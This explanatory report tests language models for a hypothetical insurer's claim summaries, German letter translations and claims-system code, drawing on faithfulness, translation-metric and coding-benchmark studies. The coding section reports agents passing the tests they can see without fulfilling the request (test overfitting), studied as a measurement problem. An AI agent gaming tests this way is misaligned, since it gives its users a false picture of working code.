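Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained one of these kinds of broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the models' summaries contained one, first when the models were simply asked for a summary and then when they were also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

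| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, for reasons that remain unclear, so it is worth testing an instruction before relying on it. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

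Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three GPT and DeepSeek models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for a journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The standard was strict enough that changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counted as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. All the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. *Generics in science communication* (2026) still warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept.

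The largest study of news, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested question answering rather than summarisation alone. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants had to find their own sources, so a bad answer could result from a poor search as well as a poor summary. Journalists evaluated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

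They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was at fault in 31%, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. For the insurer, the differences between questions are more useful than the totals. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's changing death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Facts that change over time caused trouble here, as amendments do in the insurer's files.

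In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in its first study to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round. The nearest successor is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, whose staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four. In a claim file, the same faults would appear as superseded terms and missing qualifications.

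### Automatic faithfulness detectors

An expert needs a long time to check 20 claims against a large file, so researchers have built software to do it. The older kind uses natural language inference, the task that Kohli gave nine LLM judges. It takes the source and one sentence of the summary, and estimates the probabilities that the source supports the sentence (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The summary's score is usually the average entailment probability of its sentences, or the share of sentences whose entailment probability is above a threshold.

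Williams used a small detector of this kind on all 1,800 trial summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.304 with the annotator's overall marks, but only at −0.058 with the marks for unsupported claims, the most common fault. With 51 summaries, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Williams explains that a plausible addition may score normally because nothing in the record contradicts it. A good detector, though, should class such a statement as neither supported nor contradicted. This one gave low entailment scores to most sentences from all three models, so it may have been too weak to pick out the invented ones.

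A detector with this blind spot can also make an improvement hard to interpret. When Williams gave the models relevant research abstracts as background, the average entailment score rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise was too consistent to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the models made fewer unsupported claims.

Newer detectors are language models trained for the job. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one called FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters, a small number by current standards. It reads a document and a claim, then gives a verdict and an explanation. For its training data, they used a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, to write verdicts and explanations for about 52,000 examples. They kept 28,000 after discarding those that had wrong verdicts, had unhelpful explanations or did too little to help with other kinds of case. A second stage of training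 rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

The detector was tested on 12 tasks and scored by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it flags. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a detector can't score well by approving every claim.

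| Detector | Average of 12 tasks | News summaries (CNN) | Meeting summaries | Claims that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 82.9 |

FaithLens matched GPT-5.2 overall and cost about 10 cents for 1,200 checks, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. The older AlignScore did reasonably well on average but very badly on one set of news summaries, so the insurer can't tell from an average over many tasks how a detector will do on claim files. Splitting the claims further changed the scores of FaithLens and GPT-5.2 by only 0.2 points. Splitting them may still help a human reviewer see exactly which statement is in doubt.

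Even a good detector can raise too many false alarms on whole summaries. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct claims, and each summary contains 20 claims, about 18% of correct summaries will have at least one flag. The insurer would have to recheck about 8,800 correct summaries a year. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of correct claims, nearly two-thirds of correct summaries would have at least one flag.

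Claim files contain several things that are likely to confuse detectors:

- **Long sources.** If a file is too long for the detector, software has to divide it or select passages. A detector that receives only the policy of 1 January will find support for an excess of £250.
- **Tables.** Text extraction can separate a number from its row and column headings. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on text only, so their results don't cover scanned forms or images of tables.
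- **Inference across passages.** "The house had been empty for more than 30 days" combines dates from the letter and the claim form. No single passage contains it, so a detector may flag it as unsupported.

FaithLens also gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a lost qualification. A detector that starts from the claims in a summary can't find omissions, but the insurer can reverse the check to test whether the summary supports each fact on the required list.

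Like any LLM judge, a detector needs to be checked against experts' marks. The insurer can also test it with planted errors. Lakara and colleagues made false summaries for training by replacing names and other details in correct ones, then adding unsupported information while keeping the style the same. The insurer could put the old excess into 100 correct summaries of amended files and count how many the detector catches. Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, so the insurer can reject a detector that misses many of them, but catching most of them is only weak evidence that a detector works.

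### What hallucination leaderboards measure

Vendors often quote the leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and summarising business documents. Each model summarises the same documents, and Vectara uses its own detector, HHEM, to check whether each summary is consistent with its source. In the August 2025 results, the best model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, and several others were below 1%. Vectara has since introduced a larger and harder set of documents to reflect business use more closely.

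Those low rates came from summaries that mostly averaged 60 to 90 words. A short summary makes few claims, so it has few chances to be wrong, and leaving out a decisive fact doesn't hurt its score. Models can also avoid errors by not answering. Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% but answered only 89.5% of the time. The difference between 0.6% and 0.9% may be smaller than the detector's own error. Vectara has an interest in the results, since one of its own models was among the leaders at 0.9%. As with other published scores, a buyer can use the leaderboard only to rule out weak models.

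### Tests aimed at systematic faults

The insurer can use four perturbations to look for predictable faults in summaries.

The insurer can test whether the position of a key fact matters by taking 100 long files and putting the letter about an empty house near the beginning, in the middle and near the end of each in turn, without changing anything else. Each document should keep its date so that moving it doesn't change its meaning. The insurer then counts how often the summary mentions the letter. Suppose 12 files pass only when the letter is near the beginning and 2 pass only when it is in the middle. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Position may well matter, since Liu and colleagues found that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers do.

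A related test removes the fact altogether. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* uses 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a figure that a document doesn't contain, with material at the beginning, middle and end of a long input. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, so its result isn't directly comparable. The insurer could delete every mention of the excess from a file and check that the summary says the figure is missing.

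To test whether the model reports superseded terms, the insurer can add a later correction to a file. It already has files with amendments from before and after the loss. It can make the test harder by putting the correction in a covering letter instead of on its own page, placing it 100 pages after the original, or adding another amendment that cancels it. If the model fails only when the correction is in a letter, the insurer may be able to fix the problem by having staff enter amendments in a separate field.

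To test whether a model confuses people with similar names, the insurer can make two versions of a file, one with Maria and Martin Hale and the other with Maria Hale and Peter Novak. It then checks whether each summary correctly identifies who made the claim and who reported that the house was empty. Errors that appear only in the summary of the first version are probably due to the similar names. Some documents should use "M. Hale", as real letters do, provided that a careful reader could still work out which person wrote them. If nobody could tell, the summary should say that the writer is unclear.

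Finally, the insurer can vary the requested length, for example to 50, 150 and 400 words. Short summaries leave less room for required facts and qualifications, while long ones contain more claims that could be wrong. The insurer should measure faithfulness and coverage at each length and also look for contradictions between the versions, though these may be rare. *SciZoom* (2026) compared summaries of scientific papers at several levels of compression and found contradictions in at most 0.4% of comparisons for each of five models. Versions that agree can still all be wrong, so the insurer should check each one against the file. If coverage falls sharply at 50 words but hardly differs between 150 and 400, the insurer has good reason to ask for 150.

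## Testing translation

Anyone on the hypothetical insurer's claims team can check a summary against its file. Suppose the insurer also wants a model to translate its decision letters into German, which nobody on the team reads. The team can't tell a correct translation from one that is fluent but wrong, and the customer never sees the English original. Both may not notice an error until it leads to a wrong payment or a missed deadline.

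The insurer therefore has to hire people who read both languages, but it can't judge their work either, so it needs a way to test its reviewers as well as the model. It should also make full use of checks that require no German.

### Errors that recur

These invented examples show the usual ways in which a translated letter goes wrong.

| Error | English letter | What the German letter tells the customer |
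|---|---|---|
| Negation | "We do not cover frost damage." | The insurer covers frost damage. |
| Number or unit | "The leak came from a 3-inch pipe." | The pipe measured 3 centimetres. |
| Name | "Mr Baker inspected the house." | Herr Bäcker inspected it, because the model translated the surname. |
| Terminology | "Your excess is £500." | The customer has a surplus of £500 (*Überschuss* instead of *Selbstbeteiligung*). |
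| Formality | "You can appeal." | The same, but with *du*, the form for friends and children. |
| Gender | "Your doctor sent us her report." | The doctor is a man. |
| Omission | "You must appeal by 12 July." | Nothing, because the sentence is missing. |
| Inconsistency | "Excess", used throughout | Two different German words, which look like two separate charges. |

Some of these errors are predictable from differences between the two languages. English has one word for "you" and often leaves a person's gender unstated, so translating into German requires a choice, and a model may make the same wrong one in every letter. If the application translates a long letter in pieces, the model may translate "excess" differently on later pages because its input no longer includes the first. Specialist terms are also still difficult. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), on translating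 scientific texts between English and Turkish, reports that models follow expert terminology much less well than human experts do.

Omissions can be common even in specialised translation models. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent analysed 5,000 of its previous model's translations of real-world texts. Of these, 56.0% had at least one accuracy problem, and 21.2% omitted or added something. Tencent says its new model has cut the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would bring it to about 5.5%. Both figures depend on Tencent's own LLM judge.

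A program can catch some of these errors without anyone reading German. It can check that every amount, date and policy number in the English letter also appears in the German one, that no paragraph is missing or unusually short, and that "excess" always becomes *Selbstbeteiligung*. The insurer can test negation by translating a sentence with and without the word "not". If the two German versions are identical, at least one is wrong, but a difference proves little because the wording may have changed for some other reason.

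### From matching words to trained metrics

For many years, researchers scored translations mainly by their overlap with a human translation, called the reference. The word-overlap score BLEU dates from 2002, and chrF, from 2015, counts short runs of characters instead of words. Because such scores measure wording rather than meaning, a serious error may barely lower them. Suppose the reference is:

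*Ihr Schaden ist nicht gedeckt, weil das Haus mehr als 30 Tage unbewohnt war.*

(Your damage is not covered because the house was unoccupied for more than 30 days.)

A translation that leaves out only *nicht* reverses the decision but still contains 13 of the 14 words.

COMET, from 2020, is a metric trained on human ratings to predict the score a person would give a translation. Trained metrics can recognise the same meaning in different words, but they are less reliable for languages and subjects missing from their training data, and readers can't tell from a single score what is wrong with a translation. Some versions of COMET don't need a reference translation, so an insurer can use them on letters that nobody has translated before.

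WMT, an annual conference and competition for machine translation, tests these metrics against human judgments. The table gives some of its 2026 results, averaged over eight language directions, as reprinted in *Hy-MT3*. The two columns of scores use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Grader | Needs a reference | Agreement with people on individual passages | Agreement with people on ranking whole systems |
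|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, as an LLM judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |

Gemini did better without a reference translation than the older metrics did with one. For individual passages, this is a recent change. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that in WMT's 2025 results, LLM judges were best at ranking whole systems but worse than simpler similarity measures on single passages. They were also poor at locating errors. The best scored 9% to 13% on a measure of overlap with the errors that people had marked, compared with 47% for human annotators.

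WMT still bases its official ranking on human judgment. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic metrics and warned that they may favour systems that produce several translations and use a similar metric to choose one. For Bhojpuri and Maasai it used only a version of chrF, because nobody knew whether the other metrics worked for those languages. The 2025 competition covered 30 language pairs, and people judged the translations for only half of them.

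### Marking errors with MQM and ESA

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each stretch of text that contains an error and records its type and severity. A formula then calculates the score. In the usual version, a major error costs 5 points, a minor error 1 and a punctuation error 0.1. Suppose the insurer's English letter contains this sentence:

"Ms Weber, your damage is not covered because the house was unoccupied for more than 30 days, but you can appeal until 12 July."

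The model translates it as:

*Frau Weber Ihr Schaden ist gedeckt, weil das Haus mehr als 30 Tage unbewohnt war, aber du kannst bis zum 12. Juli Widerspruch einlegen.*

| Marked text | Error type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ist gedeckt* ("is covered") | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| *du kannst* (informal "you can") | Register | Minor | 1 |
| No comma after *Weber* | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
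| Total | | | 6.1 |

If the letter has 20 sentences and the other 19 are perfect, the average penalty is 6.1 / 20, or about 0.3 points per sentence. Another model's translation might give the decision correctly but contain ten slightly awkward sentences, for an average of 10 / 20, or 0.5. By this measure, the letter that gives Ms Weber the opposite of the real decision is the better translation. In a test of 100 letters of this length with no other errors, that mistake would add only 0.003 points to the average.

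Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. The annotator marks each error as major or minor, without giving its type, then chooses a score from 0 to 100. The guidelines reserve 95 to 100 for perfect translations and 6 to 66 for those with major mistakes. Averaging causes the same problem here. If Ms Weber's sentence scores 30 and the other 19 score 100, the letter averages 96.5, which falls in the range for perfect translations.

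The insurer should therefore report the share of letters with at least one major error, and allow no reversed decisions in the test. The average is still useful for comparing how well two models write, and annotators can make that comparison by judging both translations together. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried this with English-to-Japanese translations by 12 models and found that it took less time and gave more consistent results than judging each translation separately. WMT (2026) also planned to have people compare translations this way in its latest round, in which many language pairs have no human reference translation.

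### How far people and models agree

In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple published a comparison of translation errors marked by people and by language models. Their largest collection contained passages from web pages in 70 language pairs, and two annotators independently marked each passage using MQM. They also used existing MQM marks for two language pairs and ESA marks for 14. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B adapted versions of the annotators' instructions.

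The researchers replaced one annotator at a time with a model and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. By convention, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667.

Gemini agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly less in 7. The other 38 showed no significant difference. Twenty of the 25 pairs did not include English, and people agreed with each other least on such pairs. Nearly all the results, for people and models alike, were below the threshold of 0.667. The researchers concede that this threshold may be too strict for such a subjective task, but still conclude that the models aren't yet a reliable substitute for people.

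People did better with the simpler ESA scores. In 20 of the 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, such as news or fiction, Gemini agreed with people significantly less than they agreed with each other. It agreed with them significantly more in 8.

Agreement on the errors themselves was also low. On a scale where 1 means that two annotators marked all the same errors, pairs of people scored 0.36 across the 70 language pairs, even though an overlap of one character counted as a match. For omissions in the older MQM data, pairs of people scored 0.36 and Gemini scored 0.30 against people, but the other three models scored only 0.06 to 0.15. The insurer shouldn't rely on an LLM judge alone to find a missing sentence about appeals.

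The models did worst on Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were instead in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The instructions said to score any translation in the wrong variety zero. Human graders did so, with agreement above 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right. A deployer can test for this by giving the grader a good translation in the wrong variety.

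An LLM judge can still help to find poor human work. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the two sets of human marks hardly agreed, but Gemini's marks were much closer to one set than to the other, which suggests a problem with one of the human sets. An insurer that sees the same pattern should ask a third person to examine the disputed passages, because the model could also be wrong, as it was in Egyptian Arabic.

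### How many severe errors a grader finds

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, looked specifically at severe errors. Most of the team works at Yandex, which runs a translation service. Three expert linguists independently marked 600 English-to-Russian translations on a severity scale from 1 to 5, and errors rated 4 or 5 counted as severe. Two experts' marks served as the answer key, and the third's showed how well another expert would do.

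Recall, also called sensitivity, is here the share of severe errors in the key that a grader marked at all. Precision is the share of the grader's severe marks that matched a severe error in the key.

| Grader | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators from WMT's own evaluation | 26.6% | 62.8% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained metric that marks errors | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with GEMBA-MQM, an established set of instructions | 39.6% | 51.1% |
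| Another expert | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with the team's instructions and examples | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with the same instructions and examples | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| Three models, with a final model combining their marks | 82.0% | 70.6% |

A recall of about 40% means the grader misses about three in five severe errors. If one in ten of the insurer's letters contained a single severe error, and staff corrected everything the grader marked, about six letters in a hundred would still go out with a severe error. About half of the grader's severe marks would also be wrong by the experts' standard. Such a grader may help compare two models, but a letter with no marks isn't necessarily safe to send.

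Experts disagree with each other, so another expert would also have missed or disputed some of the errors that the grader missed. The fair comparison for the grader's 40% is therefore the 65% that another expert achieved.

The same model closed that gap when it was given better instructions and examples. The team gave GPT-5.2 a short task description and two marked translations that covered most types and severities of error. Several experts had agreed on the marks. When the team instead used examples with WMT's less careful marks, the model performed worse overall than it did with no examples. An organisation writing its own instructions should therefore spend its experts' time on a few examples that they all agree on, rather than on many.

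The WMT annotators' result shows the risk of relying on quick human review. They spent about 68 seconds on each passage, compared with a median of 14 minutes for the experts. The team estimated that marking 10,000 passages would cost $48,920 with one expert, $1,720 with the combined models and $85 with GPT-5.4 alone.

In five other language pairs, the combined models also found more of the severe errors than a second human annotator, with recall between 54% and 79%. But for English to Italian and English to Chinese, about one in ten of all the models' marks matched the human ones. The annotators had marked few errors in those texts, so some of the unmatched marks may be real errors and others false alarms.

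Decision letters contain personal data, which the insurer may not want to send to another company. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which an organisation can run itself, agreed well with people when ranking translation systems. The WMT results show that ranking systems is easier than judging individual passages, so the insurer would still have to test how many severe errors such a model misses.

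### Challenge sets

A challenge set tests graders on known types of error. Each item pairs a good translation with one containing a single planted error, such as a changed number or a missing negation, and the grader should score the good one higher. ACES is a well-known challenge set. Span-ACES also records where the error is, so it can test whether a grader marks the right words.

Translations in Span-ACES may contain errors besides the planted one, and a grader that correctly marks those loses points. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by moving each planted error into a human translation of the same sentence, which was less likely to contain other errors. They discarded unclear cases, leaving 1,407 items.

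Mistral-Large, one of the models tested, found 71% of the planted errors of meaning when it was allowed to mark up to three extra words on either side. In a separate test on real machine translations, it found only 17% of the errors that professional translators had marked. The tests used different texts and matching rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap supports the suspicion that planted errors are easier to find than real ones.

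The insurer can make a small challenge set from its own letters. A professional translator prepares 100 correct German sentences and a second version of each with one error, such as a missing *nicht*, a changed deadline or *du* instead of *Sie*. A second translator confirms that the correct versions contain no errors. The insurer can then test its LLM judge on a mix of both versions, and slip some into the work of its human reviewers. A reviewer who passes a reversed decision needs more time or clearer instructions, or needs to be replaced. The insurer doesn't need to read German to find these mistakes.

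### What back-translation can hide

People who can't read a translation can use back-translation to look for errors. The insurer has the German letter translated back into English and compares the result with the original. This can reveal a missing sentence, a wrong date or a reversed decision, and it costs very little.

Translating a letter back into English can also make a wrong translation look right. If the model translates the insurance term "excess" as *Überschuss*, the German is wrong, but "excess" is a normal English translation of *Überschuss*, so the original word comes back, which hides the error. Both *du* and *Sie* become "you", so the English doesn't show whether the German was polite. It may not show a doctor's gender either.

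A language model may also repair a bad sentence as it translates. It could turn garbled German into sensible English, or restore a missing "not" because the sentence makes little sense without one. If the same model translates in both directions, it may make the same mistake both times.

The opposite mistake, flagging a correct letter, is less serious but wastes time. The letter may come back with "vacant" instead of "unoccupied", or the second translation may introduce an error of its own. The insurer should use a different company's model to translate the letter back into English, never show it the original, and ask a reviewer to check any change of meaning. An unchanged meaning is weak evidence that the German is right and no evidence about its formality. Running the challenge set through the same process would show which kinds of error it misses.

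### Smaller languages and translated benchmarks

Good results in German are weak evidence of good results in Cantonese or Tibetan. *Hy-MT3* reports scores out of 100 from an LLM judge for translation in both directions between these groups of languages.

| Model | English and well-supported languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh or Cantonese |
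|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 90.6 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model | 88.3 | 68.4 | 31.9 |

By these scores, the strongest models have almost closed the gap, while a small model or an older translation service may still be unusable in some languages. But a second LLM judge gave GPT-6.1 Sol 91.8 on the well-supported languages and only 71.8 on the last group. The two judges' scores differed by about 3 points for languages with plentiful data and by 20 for languages with little. An insurer most needs expert reviewers for the languages where such reviewers are hardest to find, and it should sample and score each language separately.

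Closely related languages can also give very different results. In *SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025), native speakers marked an average of 1.93 errors per sentence in one model's Mandarin translations and 6.38 in its Cantonese translations. The researchers deliberately chose a small, error-prone model, so current models should make far fewer errors in both languages.

Vendors often support claims about a model's performance in other languages with scores on translated benchmarks, but the translations can contain errors. Thellmann and colleagues studied science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions that DeepL, a commercial translation service, had translated into 20 European languages. In one Slovenian mathematics problem, DeepL changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong. In a French question about morality, it translated "wrong" as *faux*, meaning "false".

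The researchers tested eight models on 651 translated questions and their English originals. They estimated the effect of a translation error while allowing for whether the model could answer the question in English, and for faults in the English itself. A model was 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. By GPT-5.2's marks, 63% of the translated results involved such a question, so the overall loss was about

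0.63 × 6.8 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

This is a correlation, and questions that are difficult to translate may also be harder in other ways. The errors lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts, so the ranking hardly changed. The insurer can still use a translated benchmark to compare models within one language. But if a model scores 85% in English and 81% in Slovenian, the translated questions may account for the whole difference. Earlier research that Thellmann and colleagues cite found that machine-translated tests may instead overstate what a model can do in less-resourced languages.

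## Testing code generation

A computer can test code by running it and comparing the result with the right answer, but a test checks only the behaviour its author thought of. Tests can also miss some serious faults because they don't affect what a program does until somebody attacks it or tries to change it.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's software team wants a coding agent to maintain its claims system. The team asks the agent for a function that calculates payments on home insurance claims, with four rules:

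- The payment is the amount claimed minus the excess.
- The excess is £250 for losses before 3 June and £500 for losses from 3 June onwards.
- The insurer pays nothing if the home had been empty for more than 30 days.
- The payment is never below zero.

The agent's code could pass all the team's tests and still have any of these faults.

| What the tests can miss | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Untested behaviour | A £200 claim in July produces a payment of −£300. |
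| Security | A customer who changes the claim number in a web address sees someone else's payment. |
| Damage to other code | The agent changes how the system stores dates, and renewal letters stop going out. |
| Maintainability | The figure of £500 appears in eleven places, so the next change to the excess needs eleven edits. |
| Speed | One claim takes a second, but a day's claims take all night. |

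The team could write tests for most of these, but programmers usually write tests to check that a requested change works.

### Measuring the strength of a test suite

Mutation analysis shows how many faults a set of tests would catch. The tester makes many copies of a correct program and puts one small fault in each. These copies are called mutants. The tests catch a mutant if at least one test fails when run on it.

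Suppose the insurer's team plants 20 faults in a correct version of the payment function and its tests catch 14, or 70%. The table shows four of the 20 faults.

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| The excess is always £250 | Caught. A test with a £4,200 loss on 10 June expects £3,700 and gets £3,950. |
| The £500 excess starts on 4 June | Missed. No test has a loss on 3 June. |
| The insurer pays nothing after exactly 30 empty days | Missed. No test has a home empty for exactly 30 days. |
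| A claim smaller than the excess gives a negative payment | Missed. No test has a claim that small. |

The team then looks at the six faults that the tests missed. One turns out to be harmless, because it only checks the rule about empty homes after calculating the excess instead of before, and the payment is always the same. No test could catch that mutant, so the team leaves it out:

mutation score = faults caught / planted faults that change the result = 14/19 ≈ 74%

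The other five each show that a test is missing. Once the team adds those tests, the score is 100%, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody planted. An agent may make other kinds of mistake and, as with summaries and translations, its own mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones.

Many teams instead measure coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage is easier to calculate but a weaker guide. The insurer's tests could run every line of the payment function without including a loss on 3 June.

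### How far weak tests inflate scores

EvalPlus (2023) was an early demonstration that incorrect code can pass a benchmark with too few tests. It added 80 times more tests to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, which lowered models' pass@k by up to 28.9%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, did something similar for SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in four steps:

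1. The model writes extra tests, then loosens any that insist on irrelevant details of the original programmer's fix.
2. A program finds lines connected with the fix that no test has run, and the model writes tests for them.
3. The model writes plausible but wrong versions of the fix. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the task and whether it really behaves differently from the original.
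4. The model adds tests to catch the wrong versions that still pass, and loosens tests that reject versions judged correct.

The researchers then retested 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests. The fixes came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

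The steps also show that coverage is not enough. After the first step, the tests rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised that number only to 198, while adding tests against the wrong versions raised it to 251.

In one task, 25 patches failed only when a database password was a number instead of text, a case the original request may not have covered. Stronger tests can also be unfair, a problem OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark's original tests. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which their new tests required details of the original fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Excluding the 53 tasks instead gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%, so the problem doesn't depend on those corrections.

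They also examined 100 of the rejected patches. Of these, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Another six got a boundary wrong, as a payment function would if it started the new excess on 4 June.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Agents originally scored much lower on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but stronger tests still cut their average score by 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on Verified.

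### Tests the agent can see

Coding agents usually run tests while they work and revise the code until it passes. This improves the code but makes the tests less useful as evidence, because an agent can pass the tests without fulfilling the request.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often patches that pass generated tests fail the benchmark's hidden tests. They had a model write a patch for each of 449 tasks and generate a test from each task's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%. When Claude could revise its failed attempts up to 15 times, another 22 patches passed the generated test, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests.

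Even good tests of the requested change can miss damage to other parts of the system. When the researchers showed the models the hidden tests of the new behaviour, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something that had worked. Both models are old, so current rates may be much lower. The insurer can reduce the problem by keeping some tests hidden and running the whole system's existing tests after every change.

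### Following the specification or remembering it

Business software often implements rules that an expert has written down. If the rules resemble famous ones, a model might implement the famous version from its training data instead. *TEA-Bench-BR* (Estevam, 2026) tested for this as part of a benchmark based on how Brazil's health service screens children for autism.

Most of the benchmark's 144 tasks use three fictitious questionnaires. A program chooses each task's cut-off scores and other details, writes the specification in Portuguese and calculates the right answers, so it can produce new tasks if the old ones leak. The tasks' 6,798 hidden test cases caught all 1,955 mutants that could behave differently from the correct program. Estevam points out that the mutants and the test cases target the same boundaries, so this result doesn't show that the cases would catch every fault.

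For the memory test, Estevam used the PHQ-9, a well-known depression questionnaire, in three versions:

| Version | Name | Order of questions | Cut-off scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | PHQ-9 | Original | Original |
| Synthetic | Invented | Shuffled | Changed |
| Trap | PHQ-9 | Original | Changed |

An agent that relied on memory would apply the original cut-offs in the trap version. The two agents tested ran on the 12- and 31-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma 4, and neither made any errors that matched the original rules. The larger model's only mistakes were in checking data types, such as accepting "true" where the specification required a number.

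This is encouraging, but the trap specification stated the new cut-offs explicitly, and a model may be more likely to fall back on memory when a specification is vague. The insurer can make its own trap by asking for a function that adds VAT at a made-up rate of 17% and checking whether the code uses that or the real UK rate of 20%. It can then repeat the test with the made-up rate in a separate document that the agent has to find.

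The benchmark's other results show why passing most tests isn't enough. In the most complex tasks, which combine several questionnaires and export the results to the national health network, the larger model's code passed 99.3% of the hidden cases but was completely right in only 78.7% of attempts. It solved every one of these tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but only 47.2% of them all three times (pass^3). Every attempt by the larger model ended with the visible tests passing, yet 19.4% of its attempts failed at least one hidden case.

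The language of the specification also affected the success rate. On the same complex tasks, the larger model succeeded 78.7% of the time in Portuguese and 57.4% in English. Both versions said that a clinic's code must have seven digits, but the larger model's program checked this in 98 of 108 attempts from the Portuguese and only 70 of 108 from the English. The smaller model's program checked it more often when the specification was in English. An organisation that writes specifications in two languages should therefore test both.

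### Security flaws

Ordinary tests use the inputs that honest users would give a program, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. Researchers studying security therefore need to either use software to scan the code for known weaknesses or attack the running program.

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviews both kinds of study and reruns some benchmarks on current models.

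| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Prompted an early version of GitHub Copilot with situations that invite serious weaknesses | About 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable |
| BaxBench | Attacked complete server programs written by models | Attacks succeeded on around half of the programs that worked correctly |
| SusVibes, rerun by Kadam | Gave current agents tasks from real software projects | Agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks |

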